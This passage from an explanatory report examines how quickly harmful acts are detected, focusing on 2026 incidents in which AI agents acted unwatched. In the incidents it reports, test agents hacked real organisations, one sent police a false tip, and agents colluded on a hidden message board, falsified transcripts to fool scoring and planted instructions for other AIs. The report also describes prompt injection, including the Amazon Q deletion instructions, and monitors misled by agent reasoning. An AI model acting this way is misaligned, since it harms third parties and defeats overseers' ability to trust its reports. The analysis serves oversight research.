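UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to monitor their vehicles for cyberattacks after selling them, respond to attacks, and report to the authorities at least once a year. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not use it, so it does not bind Waymo's fleet there. Giving this job to manufacturers makes sense because they can compare events across thousands of cars, while a driver sees only what happens in one. The regulation doesn't set a maximum detection time either.

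No published study seems to show that either rule has made detection faster. The nearest evidence concerns industrial security rules in general. In Christopher's report, 72% of organisations had spent more on logging, monitoring and detection because of regulation. Regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half as many financial losses and safety problems. They may also be larger and better funded, which could explain the difference. Only about six respondents can have had an incident that put safety at risk, so the safety comparison could be between two cases and four.

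## Incidents with AI agents that run unwatched

AI agents are programs that use language models and tools such as a web browser to carry out long, multi-step tasks. In 2026 several organisations disclosed that their agents had done things nobody asked for, mostly during tests. These incidents are relevant to detection time, because agents often run for hours with nobody watching and leave a dated record of what they did. They are not evidence about accident rates, because almost none of them involved safety-critical work.

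Supervisors mostly read that record afterwards because there is too much to watch live. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 past test runs. At ten minutes a run, one person would have needed about 12 years of full-time work. The runs that turned out to matter had each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Supervisors therefore usually store a transcript of the agent's actions and written reasoning and have software search it later. Unlike the log at the unstaffed pumping station, this transcript may go unread the next morning.

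The table shows the time between the agents' first known harmful act and when the organisation running them noticed. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models.

| Who ran the agents | What the agents did | Began | Noticed | Delay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems during a test | January | August | About 7 months | Stored transcripts |
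| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations' systems during tests | April onwards | 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest | Stored transcripts |
| Anthropic | Sent police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Test logs |
| OpenAI | Broke into another company's systems | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about something else |
| AISI | Targeted real people and organisations | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days at most | A network alert |

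### Found in the logs

Anthropic began searching for incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It found three cases by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model doing a hacking exercise had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the model attacked real organisations. One model published a malicious package in a public software library. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

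The search took a day, so the three-month delay came from not looking. In the detection model's terms, each search had a good chance of success, but almost none took place until OpenAI's news prompted one.

The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the January case only while gathering material for outside investigators. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that this found the four known cases and nothing else as serious.

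Recognising the cause took longer than noticing the break-ins. In July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure, in which the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Six weeks later, after re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also pursued the task recklessly and discounted clear signs that the systems were real. The first explanation was reasonable but incomplete, much like the engineers' diagnosis of a mechanical fault at the Saudi refinery. Fixing only the internet connection would not have corrected the models' recklessness.

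Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test in which it invented and carried out small tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about the murder had a form for submitting information. The model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

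Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the discovery of the false tip to 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay unacceptable. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it also removed the best chance that somebody outside Anthropic would notice.

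Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and rates the impact of each as minimal. The low impact probably helps explain the long delay, since nobody has a reason to complain about a harmless action.

### Alerts that people explained away

There were several alerts during the OpenAI incident, and the first ones did not stop it. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but by mid-May some were leaving each other messages on an internal software service. Around 26 May an internal team noticed this and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

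On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of it. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand how significant the messages were.

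Agents then set up a new message board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within five days and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data were affected. A third alert, on 19 July, concerned agents inside OpenAI's systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the intrusion.

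OpenAI therefore took nine days to recognise the attack on Hugging Face, and did so almost eight weeks after its staff first saw agents online without permission. More alerts might not have helped, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious traffic and the staff had an innocent explanation for it, as the Polish heat plant's staff did with their contractors. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

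*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the period up to 13 July. Two of the researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the attack's height, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part. The agents' failures were far from independent, because one agent's discovery quickly became available to all the others.

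The same investigation found that logs read after an incident can be false. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked were false in places. All the falsifications were small, and the agents' written reasoning indicated that they were trying to fool the test's automatic scoring, not human investigators. A supervisor who reads only transcripts has no other source to check them against. Here the written reasoning served as a second source, since the agents had apparently not tried to falsify it.

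AISI caught its incident much faster. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through a network that hides the sender's identity. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and shut down every run within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They then found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

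These cases suggest that live alerts work faster than stored logs, but the comparison is unfair because data leaving through an anonymity network is easier to notice than a single web form, which looks like any other. AISI also had some luck, because the alert came from general network monitoring rather than from anything built to watch the test.

### When an outsider gives the orders

In all five cases the agents went wrong without any outsider tampering with them, so the incidents were faults. However, a faulty agent that keeps trying new routes resembles an intruder more than a stuck sensor.

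An outsider can also redirect an agent by hiding instructions in the web pages, emails or files it reads for its work. The agent receives these in the same form as its user's instructions, so it may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In July 2025 an outsider slipped text into the code of Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud data. Amazon sent out the altered code in an update on 17 July. Security researchers reported it six days later, and Amazon released a clean version the next day. The company said a mistake in the added code had kept it from running.

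Six days is a poor estimate of how long a working attack of that kind would go unnoticed, since users who lost their files would have complained within hours. It may be too short for an attack that quietly copies files, because nothing would be missing. The attacker needed only one change to reach everyone who installed the update, so this was a potential common-cause failure.

Instructions planted for AI systems can now come from agents as well. AISI found that one of its agents had tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. The agent also left public notes for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the notes.

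### What users do with the approve button

Many agents can ask the user's permission before each action. Mitchell and colleagues argued that people who face many requests in a row stop reading them closely. The best usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with several hundred sessions did so in more than 40%.

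Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently shifted from controlling the agent by approving every step to supervising it and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can be a sensible use of attention, and simple complacency would not explain the higher rate. But someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so the two rates measure somewhat different things. Users who persisted for hundreds of sessions may also have been more skilled from the start. The data do not include how many harmful actions each group missed, which is what matters for detection time.

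### Can AI do the watching?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intrusion was first flagged by a detection system that uses a language model to sort real signals from daily noise. AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken people days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for analysing the attack, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open model on its own computers.

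A monitor can also act before any harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks an agent's next action in real time. If the agent seems to be trying to leave its test environment, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking is much more useful than a faster search of the logs when the harm is done as soon as the agent acts, as with a false tip or a deleted file.

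Anthropic ran several monitors on the three break-ins it had studied in depth. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The filter that ships with one of its public models would have blocked all three break-ins, and the filter for its coding agent would have blocked two. These results are good, but they cover only three cases, and Anthropic already knew what it was looking for. A fair test would use incidents the developers had not seen and also count false alarms in ordinary work.

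Another monitor, which reviews an agent's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, the malicious software package. The agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot had a similar weakness, because it compared two positions that shared the same error.

In Anthropic's own experiments, separate copies of the same model were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real when they saw only the results of the agent's actions, without its reasoning. A monitor that judges the actions alone would therefore be harder to mislead in this way, but it would lose useful evidence, since in other cases the reasoning exposed the agents. Running monitors both with and without access to the reasoning, and investigating when they disagree, seems better than choosing one kind.

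Adding more monitors of the same kind may help less than the detection formula predicts, because the formula is based on monitors making mistakes independently. Two monitors that read the same persuasive reasoning could easily make the same mistake.
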